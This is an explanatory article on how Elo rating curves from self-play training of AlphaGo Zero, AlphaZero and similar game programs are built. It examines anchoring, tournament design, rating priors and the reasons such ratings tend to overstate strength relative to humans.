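# Self-play Elo curves and their translation into human-relative strength

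## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the Elo scale

In 2017, the artificial-intelligence company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which applied a more general form of the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Both learned by self-play, improving through games against themselves without studying human games. DeepMind charted their improvement as a curve of Elo ratings, which chess players have long used to express who is likely to beat whom.

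Human players also have Elo ratings, so a reader can draw a horizontal line on such a chart at the best human's rating and see when the curve crosses it. The claim that AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in four hours relies on this kind of comparison indirectly. AlphaZero took four hours to overtake Stockfish, another chess program, so the claim also depends on how strong Stockfish is relative to humans.

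### How the programs learned

AlphaGo Zero's method centres on a neural network, a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how the network takes in a board position and returns a probability for every move and a single number estimating whether the side to move will win.

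The network can play without search by choosing the move it gives the highest probability, but it plays much better with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest sum of two terms: the move's average evaluation so far, and a bonus that increases with the network's probability for the move and decreases as the search visits it more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then chose a move based on how often the search had visited each option.

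In self-play the program makes both sides' moves this way until the game ends. For every position the system stores the search's move proportions, π, and the eventual result, z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Training then changes the parameters to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's evaluation, p its move probabilities, θ the parameters and c the weight on a penalty that keeps them small. The first term pulls the evaluation towards the real result and the second pulls the network's moves towards the search's moves. Because the search usually picks better moves than the raw network, the network always has a better player to imitate, and any gain it makes strengthens the next round of search.

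Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network. AlphaGo Zero's system saved one every 1,000 steps, a step being one update on a batch of 2,048 positions. Each new checkpoint played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them, a rule called gating. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games; a second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* explains that AlphaZero works without gating: it keeps one network, updates it continually and always plays with the latest parameters. With or without gating, the developers get a series of players, from one that moves at random to the finished program, and can rate every one of them.

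### The programs and the people they played

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on machine learning in games, recounts that before AlphaGo, Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and experts thought a win over the best professionals was at least a decade away. The version that the AlphaGo Zero paper labels AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee, with larger networks and longer training, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Both versions first learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play.

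The next version, AlphaGo Master, shared AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design but first learned from human games and used handcrafted board features. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Later that year, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then a leading Chinese champion, in a match in China.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, given only the rules. After 72 hours of training, it played the version of AlphaGo Lee used in Seoul, under the same match conditions, and won 100–0. A version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues report no game between AlphaGo Zero and a person.

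DeepMind evaluated AlphaZero, like AlphaGo Zero, only against other programs. It showed preliminary results in late 2017 and published the full evaluation in *Science* a year later, according to the company's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). In chess, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000 against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. In shogi it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and in Go it won 61% against AlphaGo Zero. Only the earlier versions of AlphaGo, which were trained partly on human games, have a direct record against human players, so any comparison of AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero with humans has to rely on games against other programs.

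### The Elo formula

That journey is possible because of what an Elo rating is. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by d points, A's expected score against B is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

and, turned round, a score of p corresponds to a lead of

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Every additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Equal players have odds of 1 to 1, a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1 (an expected score of 91%), and an 800-point lead gives 100 to 1 (99%). A win counts as one and a draw as a half, which matters little in Go, where draws are rare, but a great deal in chess.

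| Expected score | Rating lead | A result with that score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | the bar for a new AlphaGo Zero checkpoint |
| 57.5% | 52 | AlphaZero against Stockfish, draws counting half |
| 61% | 78 | AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero at Go |
| 75% | 191 | three wins in four games |
| 80% | 241 | AlphaGo Lee against Lee Sedol, over five games |
| 89% | 363 | AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master |
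| 100% | no finite value | AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Lee |

In the Stockfish row, AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner (96%), but its lead is only 52 points because the other 839 games were draws. Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper that the many draws in high-level chess tend to compress its Elo scale compared with that of shogi or Go. A 100-point gap gives the same expected score in chess and Go, but it does not represent the same amount of superiority in any everyday sense. In the last row, the 100–0 result sets a minimum for the rating difference but no maximum, because a perfect score fits any sufficiently large gap.

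The methods section of the AlphaGo Zero paper gives the Elo formula with the exponential function instead of the conventional powers of ten. Under that formula, a 200-point lead would mean only a 62% chance of winning. But the paper also gives the chance as 75%, close to the 76% that base ten produces, so the printed formula looks like a slip and the ratings follow the usual convention.

The Elo formula predicts results between human players tolerably well. Rémi Coulom (2015) put online a rating list of Go professionals, computed from a large database of their games, and confirmed to a questioner that its ratings work like traditional Elo. The questioner had calculated from the list that Iyama Yuta (2,472) had a 64.5% chance of beating Yamashita Keigo (2,368), a fellow Japanese professional. Another forum member then looked up their games and found that Iyama had won 61% overall and 69% since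 2012. The estimate fell between the two figures, though one pair of players proves little.

Elo ratings are more useful than a list of match results because rating differences add. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, the formula puts A 400 ahead of C and gives A an expected score of 91% against C, even if the two have never met. This assumption is called transitivity, and every chain of comparisons from a self-taught program through another program to a human depends on it.

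### Why a scale needs an anchor

The Elo formula depends only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating would not change any of its predictions.

Coulom's list shows how far the level of the scale can drift. When the list first appeared in July 2015, Park Junghwan was first at 2,680 and Lee Sedol seventh at 2,590. Four years later a thread on the same forum, *Shin Jinseo* (2019), reported that Shin had reached 3,681, the highest rating anyone had achieved, and that neither Ke Jie nor Park had ever been above 3,665. If the rise of about a thousand points were all improvement, the Park of 2019 would have beaten the Park of 2015 in more than 99 games out of 100. That is implausible for a player who was already the world's best, so the level of the scale had evidently moved.

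This matters when a program is compared with humans. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives AlphaGo Fan a rating of 3,144, which is 464 points above the strongest human on the July 2015 list but 537 points below the strongest human in the 2019 figures. The rating alone doesn't show which comparison is valid. Someone has to fix the rating of at least one player, the anchor, in advance and measure the other ratings relative to it. If the anchor's rating is on the human scale, the others are too.

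Ratings within an isolated group of human players can be consistent with each other but wrong relative to everyone else's. *CSE702 Week 3*, a set of University at Buffalo seminar notes on chess ratings, gives the example of a region whose players are all rated 200 points too low. Their ratings work perfectly well as long as they play only each other. A program and its own checkpoints are isolated in the same way until an outsider plays one of them.

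### Where people sit on the scale

The top rating on Coulom's Go list has risen a little further since 2019. Shin Jinseo was rated 3,863 in May 2024, while Park Junghwan and a few other leading professionals were between about 3,550 and 3,700. A reasonable range for the very best human Go players is therefore about 3,600 to 3,850 on the present scale. Some professionals are rated far lower, including one with a single win in eight recorded games who was at 2,685 in early 2026.

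FIDE, the international chess federation, publishes an official rating list each month. Magnus Carlsen led it at 2,840 in December 2016, a year before AlphaZero appeared, according to ChessBase's *The new Fide ranking* (2016). He had the same rating in March 2026, according to chess.com's *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). By December 2026 he had fallen to 2,804, his lowest rating since November 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). That 36-point fall is about the size of AlphaGo Zero's gate, the margin that separated one accepted checkpoint from the next, so the human line on a chess chart can shift by that much within a year.

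The strongest player and the world champion can be different people. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) reports Gukesh Dommaraju defending the title against Javokhir Sindarov in Geneva in the same month that Carlsen led the rating list. The rating list is therefore a better guide than the title for comparing a program with the best human player.

Human ratings are less reliable at the lower end of the scale. A chess player gains or loses a fixed multiple of the difference between their actual and expected scores, and this rule keeps ratings accurate only if enough games are played between different groups of players. The Buffalo notes find ratings at the top remarkably stable from the late 1970s to the early 2010s, at least in Europe, but badly out of line below 2,000. They favour a correction that compresses the range from 1,000 to 2,000 into 1,400 to 2,000, so that a player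 at 1,500 would become 1,700. Comparing a self-play curve with a club player is therefore much less reliable than comparing it with Carlsen.

### What counts as superhuman

A program is superhuman at a game if, under stated conditions, its expected score against the strongest living player is above one half. In Elo terms, its rating is higher than that player's on a shared scale. The margin can be tiny, and the program need not be unbeatable.

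An Elo rating depends heavily on the conditions of play. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's 40-day network at 5,185 with search, at five seconds a move, and at 3,055 without search, when it played the move it rated most probable. The second rating is below AlphaGo Fan's. The two ratings differ by 2,130 points even though the parameters are the same, so it makes little sense to ask whether a network is superhuman without specifying how much search it may do before each move.

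The literature uses "superhuman" more freely. The AlphaGo Zero paper credits AlphaGo with the first superhuman performance in Go, then describes the version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, who was far from the strongest player in the world. The claim is better supported for AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1. However, Lee was 90 Elo points below the top player on Coulom's first list, and a player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of five games against him about 19% of the time.

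If a program's Elo curve passes the rating of the best human after N hours of training, "superhuman in N hours" follows only if four conditions hold. The points it gained against its own earlier versions must be worth as much against outside opponents. The anchor must place the program on the human scale without much error, through any intermediate programs. The games behind the curve, played at 0.4 seconds a move for AlphaGo Zero and one second for AlphaZero, must be a fair guide to games at the speed people play. And N must measure something a reader would recognise as the time it took to learn. How many of these conditions hold for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and how much does the conclusion change when one fails?

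## Building a rating curve from training checkpoints

To build an Elo curve from a training run, researchers hold a tournament among the saved checkpoints. They decide which checkpoints play, how to pair them, how many games they play, how much time each program gets, and how to turn the results into ratings. Some of these decisions can move a rating by a hundred points or more.

### Players and pairings

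For *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, Rigaux and Kashima (2024) trained small chess programs on a few graphics processors, saved the parameters every two, five or ten rounds of training, and treated each saved copy as a separate player. They started with ten players and had each pair play 60 games, for a total of 2,700. A matching procedure then added games until every player had met at least five others of similar strength. This saves computing time, because a game with an almost certain winner provides little information about the size of the gap in strength.

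AlphaGo Zero's system produced match results as a by-product of gating, in which each new checkpoint played 400 games against the current best. Silver and colleagues required a 55% win rate to avoid promoting a checkpoint on luck alone, and a checkpoint only as strong as the current best would pass about 2% of the time. But the gate also rejects real improvements. *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) points out that even a 20-point edge takes hundreds of games to detect reliably, and a checkpoint with that edge would pass the gate in fewer than one attempt in five. A rejection does little harm, since training continues and the next candidate arrives 1,000 steps later. However, selecting checkpoints this way can bias the ratings.

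Silver and colleagues built the AlphaGo Zero curve from evaluation games between successive versions of the player and games against outside programs whose ratings they had fixed in advance. They do not say whether the evaluation games were the same ones the gate used to compare each new checkpoint with the current best player. They may well have been, because the gate's search budget of 1,600 simulations a move takes about 0.4 seconds, the time allowed per move in the curve's games. If so, each checkpoint played mainly against the best player of its time, and few games directly connect the early and late parts of the curve.

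The number of players on the curve is also unclear. The three-day run made 700,000 training steps, and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps gives 700 checkpoints. It also produced 4.9 million self-play games, which gives 196 iterations at 25,000 games each. The curve shows one player per iteration, but the paper does not explain why the two counts differ.

AlphaZero has no gating matches between checkpoints, so its rating curve required a separate tournament. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one tournament for each game, played between AlphaZero checkpoints and one outside program: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Lee in Go. The paper reports the time per move and the program that fitted the ratings, but not the number of checkpoints, the number of games or a table of pairings. The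 AlphaGo Zero paper also has no table of pairings for its curve.

The games might also have been less varied than their number suggests. In evaluation games, both programs play the move their search visited most, whereas in self-play they pick some moves partly at random. Without that randomness, two programs can repeat the same game, and the fit would then treat each repeat as new evidence. AlphaGo Zero rotated or reflected the board at random before each network evaluation, which made repeats less likely. AlphaZero did not, and the preprint mentions no varied openings for the curve's games. Small timing differences between parallel parts of the search probably added some variety, but nobody outside DeepMind can check how much.

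### Thinking time

The two DeepMind papers use seven settings between them:

| Games | Search budget |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, self-play and gate | 1,600 simulations a move, about 0.4 seconds |
| AlphaGo Zero, curve | 0.4 seconds a move |
| AlphaGo Zero, final tournament | 5 seconds a move |
| AlphaGo Zero, matches against AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master | 2 hours a side, then three overtime periods of 60 seconds |
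| AlphaZero, self-play | 800 simulations a move (40 milliseconds in chess, 80 in shogi, 200 in Go) |
| AlphaZero, curve | 1 second a move |
| AlphaZero, 100-game matches in the 2017 preprint | 1 minute a move |

AlphaGo Zero's headline rating of 5,185 comes from the tournament played at five seconds a move, so it does not belong on the curve measured at 0.4 seconds a move, even though both describe the same network. The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero curves also measure slightly different things, because AlphaGo Zero's checkpoints played with the same amount of search as in training and AlphaZero's played with more. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second in evaluation, so at one second a move its checkpoints had roughly a hundred times the search they had used in training.

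Programs given the same thinking time can do very different amounts of search. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. In the five-second tournament, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gains more from longer thinking than Stockfish does in chess or Elmo does in shogi, so the gap between AlphaZero and Stockfish depends on the time allowed per move. With a minute a move instead of a second, AlphaZero's curve would probably have crossed Stockfish's line earlier in training.

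### From results to ratings

The rule chess federations use to update ratings works for a person who plays ten games in a tournament, but it fails for a checkpoint that plays 400. Wise gives the example of a player rated 1,250 who scores 65% against opponents also rated 1,250, which implies a lead of about 108 points. If the usual rule processes 40 such games in one batch, the new rating is 1,946, and with 400 games it is 8,210. The rule calculates the expected score from the old rating, so the correction keeps growing with the number of games. Wise's corrected version uses the new rating instead and gives 1,356.

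DeepMind used BayesElo, a free program by Rémi Coulom, who also compiled the list of Go professionals. It treats the whole tournament as a single problem. For any proposed set of ratings, the Elo formula gives a probability for every result in the pool, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole set of results. BayesElo then looks for the ratings that maximise

P(results | ratings) × p(ratings)

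The second factor is the prior, which expresses how plausible a set of ratings is before any games are played. Each player gets one fixed rating. This assumption suits checkpoints, which never change, but is doubtful for people, who improve and decline.

Solving for all the ratings at once avoids a mistake made by simpler methods such as EloStat, which rates a player as though all its games had been against one opponent of average strength. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* compares EloStat with the newer BayesElo on an example in which A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. EloStat puts B 218 points above C, although the only direct evidence about the two is a draw. BayesElo puts C 16 points above B, because C had the black pieces in that draw. An averaging method would do badly on a pool of checkpoints, because their strengths differ hugely.

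A joint fit also passes information along chains of opponents. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* gives the example of two newcomers who have played many games against each other and none against anyone else. If one then plays established players and its rating changes, the other's rating should change too, but systems that update one game at a time leave it unchanged. In a checkpoint pool, a joint fit can therefore use a modest number of games against one outside program to set the level of the entire curve.

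The prior matters most when one side wins every game, as AlphaGo Zero did against AlphaGo Lee, because without a prior no finite rating gap fits the results best. A common remedy is to add a few imaginary games. In his tests on a Go server, Coulom gave each player one virtual win and one virtual loss against an imaginary player rated zero. With BayesElo's prior, a large gap takes many wins to establish. A single win puts the winner 82 points ahead and a 10–0 result puts it 338 ahead, whereas EloStat gives 600 points in both cases.

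Rigaux and Kashima instead add one imaginary draw to every pairing. If only two players are being rated and one beats the other 100–0, this method gives a gap of 921 points, while adding one win for each side gives 802. The 119-point difference comes entirely from the choice of prior, since the games are the same.

Rigaux and Kashima's imaginary draw also limits the rating gap a match can show, to 833 points in a 60-game match. When they ran BayesElo on the same games, both methods put the players in nearly the same order, but their own rated weak players higher and strong players lower. They attribute this difference to the imaginary draw. A curve fitted with their method would understate the rating gap between the start and end of training. Their reported margins of error, about 40 to 50 points, cover only chance variation in the evaluation games. They trained each program once, so they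 could not measure how much a second training run would differ.

With enough games between well-matched players, the prior has less effect on the ratings and other settings matter more. In a thread on a computer-chess forum, *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, one contributor weakened BayesElo's prior from 2 to 0.1 and found that the spread of ratings in a chess data set changed by only 0.57%. Refitting the settings for first-move advantage and draw frequency to the same data widened the spread by 7.6%, from about 1,390 points to 1,498, almost entirely because of the draw setting. BayesElo's default values come from 29,610 games between chess programs in one series of tournaments. Draws are common between strong chess programs, so the choice of values could matter for AlphaZero's chess curve, but Silver and colleagues do not report which ones they used.

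### The printed formula and a check

The AlphaZero preprint repeats the AlphaGo Zero paper's faulty Elo formula, which uses the natural exponential with a constant of 1/400. The constant should be ln(10)/400, as Wise has it, to match the standard base-10 formula. That is about 2.3 times as large.

Under the printed formula, a 400-point lead would mean odds of only 2.7 to one instead of ten to one. BayesElo's documentation uses powers of ten, so the mistake is very probably in the description and did not affect the ratings.

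The match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master provides a test of whether the rating formula should use powers of ten or be read as printed. In the five-second tournament, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858, a gap of 327 points. With powers of ten, the formula gives AlphaGo Zero an 87% chance of winning each game, compared with 69% as printed. AlphaGo Zero won the match 89–11. A player with an 87% chance in each game would win at least 89 out of 100 about three times in ten, while a player with a 69% chance would practically never do so.

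The test provides less evidence about the quality of the ratings. A score of 89% corresponds to a 363-point lead, 36 more than the tournament gave, and the standard error over 100 games is about 55 points. So, within that precision, the gap held when the time control changed from five seconds a move to two hours a side. But the two programs had probably met in the tournament, and they share a learning algorithm and a network design. The result therefore doesn't show that a gap of 2,000 points, added up through several intermediate players, would hold equally well.

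### How the pool moves a rating

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained board-game programs with KLENT, a method that uses no search during training. In preliminary experiments, they found that changing the set of players in the pool could significantly change the ratings of programs that had stayed the same, though they do not report by how much. They also cite earlier work showing that adding redundant or biased players can manipulate Elo ratings even when the anchor stays fixed. They therefore report win rates against a fixed opponent as their main results and use Elo only as a supplement. They warn against comparing Elo ratings across papers unless the tournaments were identical, which they could not ensure because the rival methods' tournament details are not public.

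A small Othello tournament in the same paper shows how large the effect can be. Four programs played 100 games per pairing: a random mover, an open-source AlphaZero copy, a ready-made baseline program and an AlphaZero that Ota and colleagues had trained. The open-source copy scored 97% against the random mover, the baseline scored 83% against the copy, and the newly trained AlphaZero scored 58% against the baseline. These scores correspond to Elo differences of 604, 275 and 56 points.

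Ratings based only on games between neighbours would put the new AlphaZero 935 points above the random mover. An Elo fit to all six pairings, with no prior, gives a gap of 855 points. In direct games against the random mover, the new AlphaZero scored 97%, which alone implies a gap of 604 points. A 935-point lead predicts about one loss in 220 games, but the random mover took three points out of 100. Three points is a small count, but with two the direct estimate would have been 676 points, still well short of 935.

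The rating differences among the three trained programs add up almost exactly. The steps of 275 and 56 points sum to 331, and the direct match between the new AlphaZero and the open-source copy gives 330. The disagreement in this tournament comes entirely from the random player. Self-play curves also start from random play, so their total height may depend heavily on which checkpoints played each other early in training. This should have less effect on a comparison with an outside program near the top of the curve, provided that the strong checkpoints played that program directly.

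## Why ratings from self-play run too high

Self-play inflation is the part of a rating gain that appears in games among a program's own versions but not in games against other programs or people. Several explanations have been proposed, but not all of them hold up, and some apply only to curves built in a particular way.

### When rating gaps add up

If version B scores 60% against version A, and version C scores 60% against B, each gap is about 70 Elo points. Together they put C 141 points above A, which predicts that C will score 69% against A. If C does score 69% in a direct match, that match gives the same 141-point gap, and the number of intermediate players makes no difference.

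Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proved exactly when this works. A set of ratings can reproduce every win probability in a pool if and only if, for any three players i, j and k,

log(p_ij / p_ji) + log(p_jk / p_kj) + log(p_ki / p_ik) = 0

where p_ij is the probability that i beats j. In other words, adding up the rating gaps around any triangle of players must lead back to zero. If the steps between neighbouring checkpoints add up to more than the direct match shows, then either someone has measured the scores wrongly or the Elo model does not fit the pool.

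Cycles such as rock-paper-scissors are the best-known case that Elo can't fit, but Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, showed that rating gaps can fail to add up even without a cycle. In a case of the kind they describe, player 1 scores 55% against both of the others, and player 2 scores 90% against player 3. Player 1 is the best and player 3 the worst. Adding the gap between players 1 and 2 to the gap between players 2 and 3 gives player 1 a lead of 417 points over player 3, but their direct match gives a lead of 35. An Elo fit to all three pairings would even rank player 2 about 60 points above player 1.

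Adding up the gaps between successive versions can also underestimate the total gap. If version 1 scores 55% against version 2, version 2 scores 55% against version 3, and version 1 scores 90% against version 3, the chain gives 70 points and the direct match gives 382. So a poor fit to the Elo model is not enough to inflate ratings. Inflation requires results between neighbouring versions to systematically imply a larger total gap than results between distant versions.

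Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million games between strong human players on the website Lichess and found no cyclic component in the main pattern of results among pairs who had met more than 80 times. This supports the ranking of players, but it doesn't show that the Elo formula accurately predicts results across a gap of 2,000 points.

### Beating only the predecessor

The simplest way to inflate a curve is to rate each version only against the one before it. Suppose a game has three styles of play that form a cycle, and each scores 60% against the previous one. A program that trains to beat its latest version will keep moving to the next style, and each step adds 70 points to the curve. After 30 steps the rating has risen by about 2,100 points, and the program is back to the style it started with. The ratings imply that the first version would win about one game in 190,000 against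 the last, but it would actually win half, because both play the same style.

The ratings over the same 30 steps would change if distant versions also played each other. Balduzzi and colleagues show that fitted Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals its actual total. If the first 30 versions all played one another, every version would score 50% and receive the same rating. Even adding an equal number of games against the version two steps back would turn the false gain into a false loss of nearly 400 points, because each version would lose those games 60–40. If the cycle had more styles, removing the false gain would require opponents from further back.

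Cycles like this do occur among Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at results from the original AlphaGo project, including a version that used its value network (which judges positions), a version that used its policy network (which proposes moves) and Zen, an independent Go program. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version won all its games against Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to the eight programs in the data rated the loser higher in two of these three pairings. However, the cycle involved programs of different designs, one of them from outside the project, so it does not show that successive checkpoints of one Go program form cycles.

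*ShuttleArena* (2026) provides evidence from checkpoints themselves, though in a rather different game. It trained simulated badminton players by self-play, then had saved checkpoints play 200 rallies against each opponent in a fixed pool. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but a player could do well against recent opponents and still be vulnerable to an older style. Such partial cycles would raise a chained curve by less than 70 points a step, on top of any real progress.

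How much this affects DeepMind's curves depends on which players met. AlphaGo Zero's curve is more likely to be affected than AlphaZero's because it relies partly on games between successive players. AlphaZero's tournament would reveal a cycle if distant iterations played each other often enough, but Silver and colleagues did not publish the pairings.

### More comparisons, higher ratings

The clearest demonstration of inflation within a single run comes from *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), Facebook's open-source re-creation of AlphaZero for Go. The paper rates a program trained for 1.5 million steps in three ways. The first two chain together win rates between consecutive saved models, using models saved 25,000 steps apart in one case and 50,000 in the other. The third runs a tournament among the models in the wider-spaced set and rates them by Nash averaging, a method from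 Balduzzi and colleagues. The chain with closer spacing rose higher. Both chains climbed fairly steadily, while Nash averaging showed the program losing skill in places, particularly between steps 300,000 and 400,000.

Nash averaging converts every win rate into log-odds. It then finds a mixture of players from the pool, meaning a probability of choosing each one, that no other mixture beats on average. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture. If one player beats all the others, the mixture consists of that player alone, and each rating is the log-odds against that player. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture is a third of each, and all three receive the same rating.

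Nash averaging also ignores duplicate players, unlike Elo. Balduzzi and colleagues take three players in a cycle, each beating the next about 99% of the time, and add a second copy of one of them. Simple averaging of log-odds, which they treat as essentially what Elo does, then rates the player who beats the copied one 200 points above average and the player who loses to it 200 points below. Nash averaging still rates them all equal. Checkpoints saved close together are near-duplicates, so if a pool is crowded with versions of one style, Elo will overrate any version that beats that style. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, an older idea from voting theory, extended to a wider class of contests.

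Tian and colleagues give two reasons why their chained ratings are inflated. One is that a model's rating rises whenever it beats its immediate predecessor, regardless of how it does against earlier models. The dip supports this. If results had followed the Elo formula, a model that had become weaker would have lost to its predecessor, and its chained rating would have fallen. The ratings instead kept rising through a real loss of skill, so models were beating their predecessors while doing worse against the rest of the pool.

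That argument depends on the dip being real, and Nash averaging can exaggerate a dip. In a three-player example from Balduzzi and colleagues, a tiny change in the results lowers one player's rating by the equivalent of 260 points because the best mixture suddenly changes. But temporary losses of skill are plausible, since Tian and colleagues found that their program's strength against fixed opponents fluctuated considerably throughout training.

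Their other reason is that adding more links to the chain tends to raise the ratings "due to the nonlinear logit form" of the Elo calculation. The logit, which turns a win rate into log-odds, cannot be the cause by itself, because it makes gaps add up when results follow the Elo formula. Ten steps with a 60% score each total 704 points. If the formula holds, each version scores 69% against the version two steps earlier, and five of these double steps also total 704 points.

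The curvature of the logit has two smaller effects, and neither explains what Tian and colleagues saw. First, if a player's margin over 50% grew by ten percentage points per step, two steps would give a direct score of 70%, which is worth 147 points. Adding the ratings for two 60% scores gives 141, so the chained rating would be slightly lower than the direct one. Second, noisy win rates above 50% yield slightly high ratings on average, but at a true score of 60% over 400 games the excess is about 0.2 points per link.

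Adding more links to a chain of comparisons raises the total rating gain when a version does worse against distant predecessors than its results against recent ones imply. Suppose that after the ten steps of 60%, the last version scored only 85% against the first, instead of the 98% that the formula predicts. The direct match would then give a gap of 301 points, less than half of the chained total of 704. Closer spacing adds more links, and each one can include an advantage that works only against the immediate predecessor. The gap between the two chained curves in *ELF OpenGo* is therefore evidence that the program's rating differences were not additive, and the spacing of the comparisons determined how much this inflated the rating.

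### Lucky promotions

A gate like AlphaGo Zero's introduces inflation of a different kind. It can happen even if every result follows the Elo formula perfectly.

If a candidate must score at least 55% in a 400-game match to replace the current version, roughly 2% of candidates that are only as strong as the current version will pass by luck, with an average score of about 56%. If the same games determine the ratings, each such pass raises the curve by about 42 Elo points although the program has not improved. Later games don't correct this, because the new version plays its successors and not the version it replaced.

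Self-play ratings also overstate genuine improvements. The table gives approximate figures for a 400-game match in which a candidate must score more than 55% to pass.

| True lead over current best | Chance of passing | Average lead credited to those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | 42 points |
| 20 points | 18% | 45 points |
| 35 points | 48% | 49 points |
| 70 points | 98% | 71 points |

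The excess nearly disappears when each version is much stronger than the last, as it usually is early in training. It matters most when progress has slowed and most new versions are promoted by narrow margins.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a Go program on a small 9×9 board. Each new network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it scored at least 55%. They first rated the networks from these games alone, which they said "clearly yields a positive bias", and later recalibrated the ratings against networks from another program.

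The 50th promotion came after 908,000 self-play games, and training stopped at 1.4 million. With one promotion attempt every 2,000 games, there were about 246 attempts in between. Promotion required a score of at least 55%, which a candidate exactly as strong as the current network would reach about 2.6% of the time, so luck alone would produce about six promotions. The list of networks runs to at least the 56th promotion, so there were at least six after the 50th. Over the last eight promotions on the list, the gating ratings rose by an average of 37 points each, barely above the 35-point minimum for a 55% score. The recalibrated ratings showed no relevant improvement over the same period.

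These numbers are consistent with a program that had stopped improving while lucky promotions kept raising its curve. But a network could also have been promoted by exploiting a weakness peculiar to its predecessor. Most of the curve's rise came earlier, when each promotion added far more than 37 points, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the inflation over the whole run.

AlphaZero's curve is free of this bias because AlphaZero had no gate. AlphaGo Zero's curve may include the bias if Silver and colleagues used its gating games to compute the ratings.

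### Shared habits

Another explanation, common among chess programmers, is that two versions of a program evaluate most positions alike. If the new version learns one type of attack that the old version fails to anticipate, it can win with that attack repeatedly. An outside opponent may already be able to defend against it, in which case the improvement wins fewer games.

CRoberson described such a change in *Issue with self play testing*, a 2018 thread on a computer-chess forum. The new version of the chess program Ares could recognize certain attacks on the king, and it gained 28 points against the old version. CRoberson thought self-play had understated the gain, which might really be twice as large. The old version never made such attacks, so the test did not measure the new version's defense against them. Other programmers replied that self-play typically overstates gains, for the reason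 given above. One of them tested every change against both his program's previous version and Stockfish, and often found that a change helped against one and hurt against the other.

Tian and colleagues had their final model play itself, with one side allowed twice as much search per move. The side with more search won 80–90% of its games as White and 55–75% as Black, which is a gain of roughly 130 to 270 Elo points when the two colors are averaged. They worried that using the same model on both sides could exaggerate the benefit, because the side with more search sees every line that its opponent considers. When they repeated the test with two different models, they still found a gain of about 200 points, so sharing a network made no obvious difference. The test is only partial, though, because both models came from the same project and learned by similar methods, and extra search is a more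 general advantage than a new attacking idea.

Similar players can also distort ratings when they come from outside the training run. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) rated AlphaZero-style programs at Connect Four against deliberately weakened copies of a perfect player. The paper acknowledges that these copies all used the same strategy, which biased the results, although the relationship between network size and rating still appeared.

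A program's rating against its own earlier versions can reveal little about how well it plays, as experiments with the game Nim show. Players take counters from several heaps, and a simple mathematical rule identifies the winning moves, so researchers can check a program against perfect play. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim and rated each new version against all of its predecessors, not just the most recent ones. With seven heaps, the rating generally rose before levelling off after about 420 rounds of training. Yet the policy network's first choice was correct about as often as a random move, and the value network did little better than chance at telling winning positions from losing ones.

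The rise in rating may still have been real, in the sense that later versions did beat earlier ones. But every version had the same gap in its understanding, so no game between them could expose it. Nash averaging would not help, because it can only use results from games within the pool.

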